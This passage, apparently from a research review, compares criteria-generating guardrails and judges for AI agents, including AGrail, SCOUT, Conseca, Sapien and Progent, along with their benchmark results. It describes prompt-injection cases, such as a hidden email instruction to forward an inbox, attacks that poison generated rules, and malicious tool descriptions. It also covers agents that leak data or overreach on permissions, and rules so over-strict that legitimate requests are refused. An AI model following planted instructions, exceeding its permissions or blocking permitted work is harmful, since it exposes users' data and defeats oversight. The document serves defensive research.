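Luo and colleagues tested AGrail on Safe-OS, a set of 100 tasks for an agent that uses a Linux shell. In the sabotage tasks, the user's request leads the agent to damage the system. In the environment tasks, as in the file move, the action is dangerous only because of what is already on the machine. The other harmful tasks contain prompt injections, and 27 tasks are harmless. AGrail worked from the three general goals and a short set of general rules. For comparison, the researchers asked the underlying models directly for a verdict.

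| Judge | Harmless tasks blocked | Sabotage missed | Prompt injection missed | Environment risk missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked directly | 50.0% | 0% | 14.3% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 47.6% | 7.7% | 61.9% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 55.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.8% | 0% | 5% |
| AGrail with GPT-4o | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0% | 10% |

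(The paper's introduction swaps the 3.8% and 5% figures. The order here follows its results table, and 5% fits the environment tasks, since it is one miss in 20.)

Without AGrail, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught most of the attacks but also blocked half of the harmless tasks. AGrail helped most by reducing these false alarms. The Executor's instruction to delete overcautious criteria may explain part of the reduction, but AGrail could also inspect the machine, while the models asked directly could not. The test does not show how much each difference contributed. The models all date from 2024, so the error rates are weak evidence about current judges.

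Generated criteria helped much less where an operator had already written the rules. On the web tasks that Xiang and colleagues used to test GuardAgent, GPT-4o reached 99.0% accuracy when given the rules and one worked example, while AGrail with GPT-4o reached 98.4%. The two methods also differed by only a few points on the hospital tasks.

The general goals also work slightly less well than goals written for a particular job. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with an instruction to check the web rules, AGrail's accuracy on a subset of the web tasks rose from 97.5% to 99.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 95.0% to 97.5% with GPT-4o.

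Memory also improved accuracy. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AGrail scored 95.6% on the web tasks without memory, 96.5% with a fixed memory built from earlier tasks, and 99.1% when it kept updating the memory during the test. When the test tasks came from different kinds of website, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 94.6%.

A weaker model used the memory less reliably. With GPT-4o-mini, AGrail scored 67.9% without memory. The paper gives two different scores with continual updates, 74.1% and 84.1%. Accuracy also varied by about eight points depending on the order of the tasks. A bad criterion saved early can affect later verdicts, and a weaker model may be less able to correct it.

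A system that learns this way offers the least protection when a task is new. In a test with attacks hidden in web pages, AGrail with GPT-4o missed some attacks in the first 30 steps and none after that.

### Does a memory of criteria still help newer models?

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) retested AGrail's approach with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small 2026 model. The test simulated a series of working days. At the end of each day, the guardrail received feedback on which of its verdicts had been wrong and updated its memory. Across two privacy benchmarks and one benchmark of harmful agent tasks, the average F1 was 0.818 without memory, 0.857 with AGrail and 0.962 with LiSA, the paper's own system.

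LiSA also stores rules in plain language, but when users' corrections call for opposite verdicts on similar cases covered by one broad rule, it writes narrower rules for each verdict. For example, an agent may usually mention that a friend attended a public lecture, but perhaps not if the lecture was a fringe political event. Removing these narrower rules lowered F1 to 0.931.

LiSA also waits for evidence before it relies on a broad rule. If a rule has been right *s* times and wrong *c* times, its confidence score is a low quantile of the distribution

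Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*)

which describes how accurate the rule is likely to be on future cases. At the 10% quantile, for example, a rule that has been right once and never wrong scores about 0.32, and one that has been right ten times scores about 0.81. A plain success rate would give both rules a perfect score. This caution matters most when users report mistakes incorrectly. With 20% of the reports reversed, LiSA's F1 was 0.917, compared with 0.854 when it used every broad rule it retrieved.

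The test was not ideal for AGrail, which was designed to revise its criteria by its own reasoning rather than from users' corrections. It still suggests that a guardrail needs information about where each criterion stops applying, as well as a stored checklist.

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying et al., 2026) builds that boundary into the criteria. Its generator reads a transcript of harmful behaviour and the three most similar harmless requests, then writes a prohibition and a matching exemption, much like the block rules and exceptions in auto mode. But it learns these pairs from past examples, so a new task benefits only if it resembles one of those examples.

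### How SCOUT investigates a finished session

*SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The judge runs after the agent has finished, so it can inspect the actual consequences. A criteria generator, which has no tools, writes the criteria, and a "probing agent" uses tools to gather evidence and then gives the verdict.

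The generator writes two lists, which the researchers call "rubrics". One is for deciding whether the agent completed the task. To write it, the generator reads only the user's request and a screenshot taken before the agent began. The list may include only requirements that the request makes definite. For example, if the user says "clean up this folder", the generator must not assume that the folder should end up empty.

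For the safety list, the generator also reads the agent's actions. SCOUT removes the agent's reasoning first, because the agent may wrongly claim that it acted safely. The prompt defines an unsafe action as one that is both damaging and beyond what a reasonable user would have expected. The generator lists up to eight actions that need judging and the steps at which they happened, but leaves the verdicts to the probing agent. If nothing looks suspicious, it writes a single line telling the probing agent to review the whole session.

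These criteria are therefore more like an investigator's leads than rules written in advance. In one session, an agent asked to combine two spreadsheets entered wrong passwords while trying to gain administrator rights. One criterion was whether the failed attempts had locked the user's account. The request alone would have given the generator no basis for this criterion. The drawback is that the agent's actions can contain text copied from an attacker's web page, which might then influence the criteria.

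The probing agent has up to 20 turns to investigate. It can run commands, operate the screen or retrieve earlier screenshots. It gives a verdict on each item and can also report an unsafe action that the generator missed.

### A receipt uploaded to a website

In the researchers' main example, a user asks for a receipt as a PDF. The agent uploads the receipt to an outside conversion service and produces the file. A judge that investigates without first writing specific criteria can confirm that the PDF exists but misses the privacy problem of the upload.

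SCOUT's generator lists the upload as a possible disclosure of personal information. It also notes that the agent opened the Files application, which the user's instructions may not have allowed. For the first item, the probing agent has to find out what the receipt contains and whether the upload went through. It looks at the receipt and the screenshots of the upload, and judges the session unsafe.

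The same division of work helped in a session about file permissions. The user asked the agent to let everyone on the computer read all files in the current folder "and any related parent directories". The agent applied this setting to the user's entire home folder. SCOUT's generator flagged the step because the home folder might contain private files. The probing agent found that the change had reached the files where the system and the browser keep passwords, and judged the task complete but unsafe. The user's wording arguably covered the home folder, so the verdict depended on what a reasonable user would have wanted.

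Some generated criteria are less useful. In another session, a user had drafted a reminder about unpaid tuition and asked the agent to look up and add the students' email addresses. The generator rightly flagged that the agent had sent the email instead of leaving that to the user, and that each student could see the others' addresses. But it also flagged that the agent possibly lacked permission to open the payment records, which the user had asked it to check.

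### Evidence-gathering tools were not enough

Chen, Yu and colleagues tested SCOUT on AutoElicit-Bench. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created this benchmark in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* by rewording ordinary computer tasks until an agent did something harmful, while keeping the wording harmless and realistic. People checked the 117 examples in the final set. SCOUT's researchers ran a new agent on these tasks, so they took the correct safety labels for its sessions from the benchmark's automatic evaluator. The scores therefore measure SCOUT's agreement with another automated judge.

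All the judges in the table received the same general definition of safety and used the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra. IRA and VAGEN are existing systems that use tools to check whether an agent completed its task. "Unsafe F1" measures how well a judge identified unsafe sessions.

| Judge | Evidence | Completion F1 | Unsafe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 43.5 | 11.1 |
| ZeroGUI | All screenshots and actions | 56.7 | 69.1 |
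| IRA | Tools | 68.6 | 38.9 |
| VAGEN | Tools | 68.7 | 29.4 |
| SCOUT | Criteria, then tools | 74.5 | 75.4 |

Tools made judges better at recognising completed tasks, because the request already specifies what to look for. Tools alone did not make judges better at assessing safety. IRA and VAGEN, which had tools, did far worse than ZeroGUI, which had none but saw every screenshot. Using Claude Sonnet 5 in VAGEN raised its unsafe F1 only to 41.7. However, IRA and VAGEN were not designed for safety judgments, and the researchers had to rebuild parts of VAGEN. SCOUT's lead over ZeroGUI was about six points, much smaller than its lead over the other two, although ZeroGUI used 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as SCOUT.

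The judges with tools also had to assess separate runs of the agent, because they needed a live machine to investigate. Small differences between these judges' results may therefore reflect differences in what the agent did.

### How much the separate generator adds

The researchers removed parts of SCOUT one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In the version without the separate generator, the judge still had to write safety criteria, but in the same prompt it used to investigate the session. The table gives the unsafe F1 for each combination of judge and agent.

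| Judge model | Agent model | Full SCOUT | Without separate generator | Without action record | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Qwen3.6-35B | 75.4 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 59.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | 69.2 | 40.9 | 63.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-35B | 54.5 | 12.5 | 48.9 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Kimi K2.5 | 71.4 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Qwen3.5-9B | 74.7 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 64.4 |

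The separate generator helped in every combination, and it helped the smallest judge, Qwen3.5-9B, most. Qwen3.5-9B was almost useless as a safety judge without the generator, but with it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Terra did with a single prompt.

But the gain also depends on the agent being judged. GPT-5.6 Terra gained 22 points when it judged Qwen3.6-35B, 9 when it judged Kimi K2.5, and 4 when it judged Qwen3.5-9B. This may be because some agents make more obvious mistakes, which a judge can notice without careful preparation, but the researchers did not test this explanation. For Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, the record of actions mattered more than the separate generator. The 22-point gain therefore does not reliably predict what another company would see with its own agent.

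### Why one prompt produced vague criteria

When Chen, Yu and colleagues used one prompt to ask a model to write criteria and then investigate, it often wrote vague criteria and quickly moved on to using its tools. They measured how many reasoning tokens each model produced while writing the criteria.

| Judge model | Single prompt | Separate prompt, one dummy tool | Separate prompt, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
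| Qwen3.5-9B | 269 | 5,910 | 9,872 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 252 | 5,916 | 6,847 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 204 | 1,099 | 1,642 |

The researchers suggest that models have learned to reason less when tools are available, because they can complete many tasks by trying something and checking the result. This trial-and-error approach works poorly for safety. A tool can confirm that a file reached a website, but the judge must first connect the upload with the personal details on the receipt and with what the user would have expected.

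The dummy-tool result only partly supports this explanation. Having the tool available reduced reasoning by 14% to 40%, while the single prompt reduced it by 88% to 97%, so most of the reduction seems to come from giving the model both jobs at once. The researchers did not report how accurate the judge was with the dummy tool, so the evidence linking less reasoning to worse verdicts is indirect. Either way, the practical step for someone building a judge is to have the model finish the criteria in a separate call before it gets any tools.

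### Using SCOUT to prevent harm

SCOUT's usual verdict comes too late to stop the receipt from leaving the computer. The SCOUT paper tests two ways of using it to prevent harm, with Qwen3.6-35B as both agent and judge. In the first, SCOUT explained what had been unsafe and the agent started over, up to twice. This lowered the share of sessions that ended up unsafe from 30.2% to 17.2%. Starting over works in a test environment that can be reset, but it cannot undo a real upload.

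In the second, SCOUT reviewed each action before it ran and blocked those it judged unsafe, which reduced the unsafe share to 19.8%. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and SCOUT had only five rounds to investigate each action. Even so, most of the benefit remained when the judge had to decide without seeing the outcome.

SCOUT was also tested on 100 tasks from SABER, a safety benchmark for coding agents. When the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, SCOUT's unsafe F1 was 43.1, compared with 4.3 for a judge that only read the session. In 82% of the unsafe sessions, at least one generated criterion pointed to a step that the benchmark had marked as harmful. The generator therefore usually directed the judge to the right place, and many of the remaining errors must have come from the verdicts. On computer-use tasks, SCOUT was weaker at detecting deliberate sabotage because it tended to focus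 on the visible outcome and give too little weight to what the agent was trying to do, which suggests one reason for such errors.

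## What should the criteria generator be allowed to read?

AGrail and SCOUT write their criteria after reading the agent's actions, which can contain text copied from an attacker's web page or email. If an attacker can alter any of what the generator reads, they may be able to shape the criteria. Withholding the actions would remove that source of attacker text, but the generator would then have less information for fitting the criteria to the task.

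Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, showed that attackers can make generated rules too strict. They studied SED, a defence that writes a new rule after each attack it detects. A hidden instruction made an agent add an outsider to a private channel, and SED responded with a rule so broad that the agent began refusing legitimate requests to add people. Success on those requests fell from 100% to 36%. SED still blocked the original injection in all 60 trials, and attempts to plant an attacker's instructions in the rules failed, so untrusted text never made the rules too loose in this experiment.

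Three research systems restrict the generator's inputs in different ways. Conseca gives it selected information that the developer trusts. Sapien gives it only the user's request and the tool documentation, with one exception. Progent also lets it read what the tools return. All three call the generated criteria "policies" and check tool calls against them mainly with ordinary software rather than a guardrail judge.

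### Conseca and trusted context

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, Google, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that writes new criteria for each request. Its generator reads the request, the documentation for the agent's tools, a few examples of good criteria, and trusted context, information that the developer assumes an attacker cannot alter. In the prototype, the trusted context was the user's name, the date and time, email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders. The generator could not read the contents of emails and files, although the agent could.

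For each tool, the generator states whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and why. In one example, Alice asks for her unread work emails and wants the agent to respond to any that are urgent. The generator writes, in effect:

- The agent may send an email if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com and the subject contains "urgent".
- The agent may not delete email, because the task does not involve deleting anything.

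If a proposed call breaks a rule, the software denies it and returns the reason so that the agent can try something else. The developer can also ask the user to approve the criteria before the agent starts. The written reasons are meant to help people spot mistakes like the one in this example. The first rule accepts any address at work.com, although according to its written reason the recipient must be on Alice's list of work contacts. The rule would also block a reply to an urgent message if the subject line didn't contain the word "urgent".

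Tsai and Bagdasarian present the choice of trusted context as a trade-off. An email address can be long enough to hide an instruction, so even a list of addresses carries some risk. But if a developer trusts the addresses on a monitored company domain, the generator can use them to write a tighter rule, such as allowing email only to myteam@work.com instead of to everyone at the company.

In a test on 20 file and email tasks, an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no restrictions. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion and none under one that banned all changes. In the security test, a planted email told the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding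 in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

A single planted email is weak evidence of security. The agent also failed the task closest to Alice's request even without restrictions, so the test cannot show whether Conseca's criteria would have interfered with that task.

### Sapien and rules that remember

Both Conseca researchers also worked on *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its generator normally receives only the user's request and the tool documentation. To make up for the missing context, Sapien's rules can refer to what the agent has already done and found.

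Suppose a user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The generator cannot identify that person, but it can still write a rule that the agent must first list the transactions and may then send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear in last week's records. The records supply the name and the amount when the agent runs, but they cannot change the rule.

Some requests give the generator too little information even for this. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the criteria and has the generator fill it once the agent has fetched the list, so the generator does read outside text. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the user chose to delegate to the list, as if its contents were part of the request. Sapien can also ask a model a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully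 summarises a document. A wrong answer cannot let the agent do anything the other rules forbid.

The security test assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the agent, and checked whether the criteria would allow any sequence of tool calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers compared Sapien with a simpler generator that lists the tools the agent may use for each task. AgentDojo consists of short banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, while Toolathlon has longer tasks across 32 applications. The table shows the share of attacks that each set of criteria ruled out.

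| Test | Sapien | List of allowed tools |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 93.2–95.2% | 82.7–86.8% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.6% | 32.4% |
| Toolathlon subset, 40 attacks, four models | 62.5–85.0% | 22.5–35.0% |

The Toolathlon attacks misuse tools that the task itself requires, so a list of tools does little to stop them. Tiffany and colleagues modelled the list on Conseca, but Conseca also restricts the arguments of each call. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much Sapien improves on Conseca.

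On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on questions of meaning that a fixed check cannot decide, such as whether the agent had written something false in a report.

With Sapien, the agent completed slightly fewer tasks than an unrestricted agent. On AgentDojo, it completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. On the Toolathlon subset, it succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45. The effect on speed was larger. Writing the criteria took 148 seconds per task on the full Toolathlon suite, and the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the criteria took about two-thirds of the total time.

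### Progent and revised rules

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) starts from the same two inputs as Sapien but revises its criteria as the agent works. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do items in an email from Alice. At first, the only clear step is finding that email, so the generator allows only that search. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account. The generator then proposes letting the agent read mail, look up the Slack account and post a message. Once the agent has found the account name, the generator restricts posting to that account.

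One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the generator, it may propose to allow sending email. Progent handles each possible revision in three steps:

1. A model decides whether the latest tool call might require new criteria. It reads the request, the tool documentation and the call, but not the result.
2. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and writes a revised set of criteria.
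3. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold, compares the revision with the current criteria.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current criteria allow and *A*(*P′*) is the set that the revision allows, Progent accepts the revision automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A revision that allows anything new is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a predefined rule. The hidden instruction can still fool the generator, but the agent cannot gain permission to send email without that approval.

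With GPT-4o as both agent and generator, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. These figures are not comparable with Sapien's, because they measure how often attacks worked against a particular agent, while Sapien's test assumed that the agent would do whatever the attacker wanted.

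In the main tests, every expansion was also approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the results reflect how well GPT-4o wrote criteria while reading attackers' text. On AgentDojo, the initial criteria alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from criteria written before the generator read any tool output. Rejecting every expansion was safer than approving them all, and careful human review reduced successful attacks to zero. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to read.

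*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on a model to filter malicious instructions out of tool outputs. The objection holds when expansions of permissions are approved automatically, although three kinds of attack on the revision step raised the attack success rate only slightly. If a careful reviewer checks expansions instead, a fooled generator can't add permissions, but it can still remove them because Progent automatically accepts every change that narrows permissions. An attacker could use this to block legitimate work, which is the kind of harm that Noor and Jiang found in SED.

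### An agent told to process the day's email

Suppose Alice tells her agent to "process today's email and deal with what you can". Her inbox holds a colleague's request for the May sales figures, a supplier's invoice, and a stranger's message with a hidden instruction to forward all her mail to an outside address. The table shows how the criteria might change as the generator receives more information.

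| Generator reads | What it can know | What it cannot know | Rule it might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | Alice wants the agent to read today's messages and act on some of them | What the agent is able to do | "Do nothing unrelated to today's email" |
| Tool documentation as well | The agent can reply, forward, delete and pay | Who wrote to Alice | "Reply only to the sender of a message read today. Do not forward, delete or pay" |
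| Sender addresses as well | A colleague, a supplier and a stranger wrote | What they want | "Reply only to the colleague and the supplier" |
| Message bodies as well | The colleague wants the May figures and the supplier wants payment | Which of these requests Alice would approve | "Send the May figures to the colleague. Ask Alice before paying" |

Tool documentation makes the biggest difference, because without it the generator cannot name an action to forbid. The rule about replying to senders also requires a system like Sapien, which can check an address against the messages the agent has read. Conseca checks each call separately, so it would need a list of addresses or a trusted domain.

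The generator can use sender addresses to exclude the stranger. But people outside the company choose their own addresses, so an attacker could register one that resembles the supplier's. A developer might therefore treat only messages from the company's own addresses as trusted context.

If the generator can read the message bodies, it can write the most useful rule in the table. But it also reads the hidden instruction, and if that instruction succeeds in influencing it, the criteria might allow the agent to forward mail to the outside address.

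Restricting the inputs does not fully solve the problem, because Alice's request gives some authority to people who email her. If she wants the agent to carry out the requests in her emails, an instruction to forward her mail looks like another such request. This is why Conseca allowed the forwarding when the user asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Tiffany and colleagues likewise warn that a request such as "handle my inbox" leads to broad permissions. Their security test counted an attack as successful if the user had delegated the decision to text that the attacker could write.

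Alice could say whose requests count, for example by asking the agent to handle only messages from her team. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) suggests a model that asks users to fill such gaps. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter system for browser agents, which rejects a request to buy a coffee maker unless the user names the website. It also asks the user to confirm the permissions before the agent begins.

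### Do isolated generators misread the task?

A generator that reads so little has to guess, which is the main objection to it. Sapien's generator wrote a rule that looked for the "London Luxury Hotel" named in the request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another task, the user mentioned a "standing order" for rent that the bank had stored as a one-time payment, so Sapien rejected a legitimate change. At other times, the generator left out a tool that the agent needed to read information.

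Meng and colleagues measured how often models misjudge what a request requires. They gave three models the request and a list of permissions that people had defined for the website, and asked for the smallest sufficient set. Across 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right set at least 94% of the time in every category. Some of the wrong sets were too strict. When a user asked the agent to create a board and then rename it, one model allowed it only to create the board. In another case, a user wanted to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, and a model allowed the agent to add it to the shopping cart.

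Choosing from a list is easier than writing rules from scratch, so Conseca's and Sapien's generators probably make more mistakes than this. *Environment Steering* (2026), which generates rules about where an agent may send data, acknowledges that some rules were too strict and others too permissive, even though its researchers checked them by hand.

Sapien lets a rule look up facts that the generator doesn't have. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The simpler generator blocked sending email because of the risk of a data leak, so the agent couldn't send a reply that the list required, and the task failed. After the agent had read the list, Sapien allowed an email only to the person who had sent the list.

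However, more detailed rules give the generator more chances to guess wrong, as happened with the hotel name. A blocked agent also does not always find another way to complete its task. In the AgentDojo runs, 11 of the 20 tasks with at least one blocked call failed.

The other answer is to change the criteria when the task turns out differently than expected. Progent does this by reading tool outputs. DRIFT (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes its first criteria from the request, then handles departures from them according to risk. It allows unplanned steps that only read data. If an unplanned step would change something or contact somebody, a model checks whether it fits the user's intent, and if it doesn't, DRIFT asks the user. Before the agent stores tool outputs, another model removes any instructions in them that conflict with the request. On AgentDojo, DRIFT reduced the success rate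 of attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 30.7% to 1.4%.

These results favour starting with an isolated generator. Sapien's errors caused at most five of 97 AgentDojo tasks to fail, and Progent's initial criteria, written without reading any tool output, stopped most attacks. Reading outputs is most justified when the user has explicitly asked the agent to follow instructions in a document, because the generator cannot otherwise know what the user wants done.

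### What each input adds and risks

Few experiments vary one input while keeping the rest of the system the same, so several of the judgments below are based only on argument.

| Input | What it adds | What it risks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The purpose of the task and some of its limits | Broad permissions if the request is vague | Benefit: experiments by Shi and colleagues and Meng and colleagues. Risk: argument |
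| Policy text | The operator's limits, which apply to every task | Little, if only the operator can edit it | Benefit: small gains in AGrail's tests. Risk: argument |
| Tool documentation | The actions and arguments that a rule can restrict | Misleading descriptions of malicious tools | Benefit: argument. Risk: failures in Progent's ASB test |
| Source description | Tighter limits on recipients and files | Trust in the wrong source, or instructions hidden in a name or address | Argument |
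| Proposed actions | Risks that arise from how the agent does the task | Attackers' text copied into a tool call | Benefit: SCOUT's experiments. Risk: argument |
| Agent's reasoning | An explanation for an unexpected action | False reassurance from a mistaken or hijacked agent | Argument |
| Tool outputs | Names, amounts and subtasks missing from the request | Criteria that an attacker has influenced | Benefit: Progent's tests. Risk: Noor and Jiang's experiment |

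Operators can enforce a policy without passing its text through the generator. Progent can apply an operator's fixed rules before the generated ones, so a mistake by the generator cannot override a ban.

Conseca, Sapien and Progent all treat tool documentation as trusted, but agents increasingly use tools from outside suppliers. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an attacker who writes a tool's description can influence how an agent uses the tool, and the criteria generator would read the same description. In Progent's ASB test, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. An operator therefore needs to vet the documentation before treating it as trusted context.

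The case for including proposed actions is stronger for a judge that reviews finished sessions, because SCOUT identified unsafe sessions less accurately without the record of actions. SCOUT leaves out the agent's reasoning and reports no test that includes it.

Tool outputs offer the most detail and carry the clearest risk. Sapien usually limits that risk by using them only as data for rules the generator has already written. Progent limits it by requiring approval before tool outputs can lead to new permissions. *ActGov* (2026) relies partly on an instruction in the generator's prompt that permissions may come only from trusted tasks. On its own, that instruction is a weaker safeguard, because the model has to follow it while reading text that may contain instructions to do the opposite.

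## How can anyone tell whether generated criteria are right?

A criteria generator that reads only trusted inputs can still write a bad list. The judge will apply that list consistently, so the verdicts alone will not reveal the problem. Someone has to read the criteria critically or test them on cases whose correct verdict they already know.

### How a list of criteria can fail

Suppose a user tells an agent to "email the May sales report to the sales team and delete the old drafts". The table shows faults that a generated list for this task might have.

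| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a risk | No criterion covers who is on the team's mailing list | The report reaches an outside contractor |
| Forbids the request | "Do not delete any files" | The judge blocks the deletion the user asked for |
| Too vague to decide | "The email must be appropriate" | Two judges read the same email and disagree |
| Repeats itself | "Send only to the sales team" and "Send to nobody outside sales" | One doubtful recipient counts twice |
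| Contradicts itself | "Ask the user before each deletion" and "Do not interrupt the user" | Every deletion breaks a rule |
| Fits one expected answer | "Attach May_sales.pdf" | The judge blocks an email that links to the report |

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine faults in lists of criteria, or "rubrics", including most of those in the table and some others. A criterion can bundle several requirements. It can also be easy to satisfy superficially. For example, if the email must state that every recipient is authorised, the agent can add that sentence even if it is false. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) defines another fault, which is requiring a factual check without supplying the facts or a way to find them. "The drafts must be out of date" has this fault if the judge cannot open the files.

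Aich and colleagues also tested whether a model can spot such faults by reading. They took 60 lists written by human experts, had a model damage them in known ways, and showed Claude Opus 4.8 the damaged and original lists. It gave the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the sound lists, and it never identified the lists that called for uncheckable facts. A simple statistical classifier named the fault in 75.0% of the damaged lists, but it relied on measurements of how each list differed from its undamaged original, and a newly generated list has no such original.

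Lists written by experts have faults too. In 10 of the 48 lists that Aich and colleagues could score, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. However, GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by simulating a panel of five experts. Bad weights would matter in a system like ShieldAgent, which weighs its rules against each other, but not in AGrail, which blocks an action if any criterion fails.

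Generated lists often omit essential criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared lists from five automated methods with short lists of essential criteria that experts wrote for 1,147 requests to chatbots. The automated lists contained between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing the experts wrote, though some of these may still have been reasonable, since the experts included only essentials.

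In one case, a user asked for a program that would translate every possible query from one database language to another. The experts' first criterion was that the answer should state that this is unrealistic. The generated criteria required full coverage and particular software libraries that the user had not mentioned. The judge using them accepted an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case and rejected an honest one.

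### Checking and repairing a draft

DiagSafe, a chatbot safety test from October 2026, adds a second pass to catch such faults. Li, Huang and colleagues built it from 3,489 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers (*Beyond Binary Labels*, 2026). For each prompt, a model reads the written policy on that kind of harm and drafts four to six yes-or-no questions about the answer. Each question has at least two exemptions, such as for answers that refuse the request or give a health warning.

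In the second pass, a model checks the draft questions against a list of requirements. Each question must cover a single risk and be decidable on its own, and the set must cover the key risks and no irrelevant ones. The model corrects any violations, or rewrites all the questions if they are poor overall.

One prompt is a request for a warm, humorous account of inhaling gas from whipped-cream canisters. Separate criteria cover instructions for making the canisters, ways of obtaining them, and descriptions of the pleasure without enough warning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answer failed only the criterion about describing the pleasure, while MiniMax-M3's failed every criterion.

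To test the method, three experts labelled 236 answers as safe or unsafe without seeing the criteria. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts' majority label when given a generic safety prompt, the written policy, or the criteria generated for the user's prompt.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Written policy | Generated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
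| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

The policy alone made little difference, so the gain came from turning it into specific questions or from the way the judge answered them. The judge had to give a one-word verdict under the generic and policy prompts, but evidence and reasoning for every question under the criteria prompt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. Hy3, one of the three judges, also wrote the criteria, but its familiarity with its own writing is unlikely to explain the result because the other two judges gained five and nine points.

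Experts separately reviewed 252 of the finished lists and found 251 reasonable. But they used the same written policies as the generator, both for this review and for labelling the answers, so if a policy left out a risk, the criteria and the labels could both have missed it. The comparison also used only finished lists, so it doesn't show how much the second pass contributed.

A second pass may not help when the model has nothing new to check against. In RubricBench, repeated refinement left Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy almost unchanged, at 58.0%, 58.6% and 58.2%. DiagSafe's second pass uses a policy and a checklist. A model reviewing criteria for an agent would need something equivalent, such as the operator's policy and the tool documentation.

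### Hard rules and principles

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes ReVeR, a system designed to prevent faults in criteria while a model writes them, whereas DiagSafe repairs criteria after they are drafted. ReVeR is not a guardrail, but produces scores for training language models. Its generator reads only the user's instruction and labels each criterion as either a hard rule, which is an explicit requirement that an acceptable answer must meet, or a principle, which describes a quality that an answer can have to a greater or lesser degree.

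Liu and Wang instruct the generator to keep a criterion only if it passes five tests:

- It follows from the instruction or the type of task.
- Good answers that differ substantially from each other could all meet it.
- It would still be useful for answers nobody has seen yet.
- It captures a condition for success or failure.
- It does not repeat another criterion.

"Attach May_sales.pdf" fails the second test, because a link to the report would serve the user just as well.

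The judge gives each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle a whole number from 0 to 100. With *h* hard rules satisfied and principle scores that average *m*, the total is

*S* = *h* + *m* / 101

The second term is less than 1, so good style can't make up for a broken hard rule. An answer that satisfies three hard rules and averages 10 on the principles scores about 3.10, while one that satisfies two and has the highest possible average scores about 2.99. This works for ranking answers, but if the list contained four hard rules, a guardrail would have to block both because each breaks at least one.

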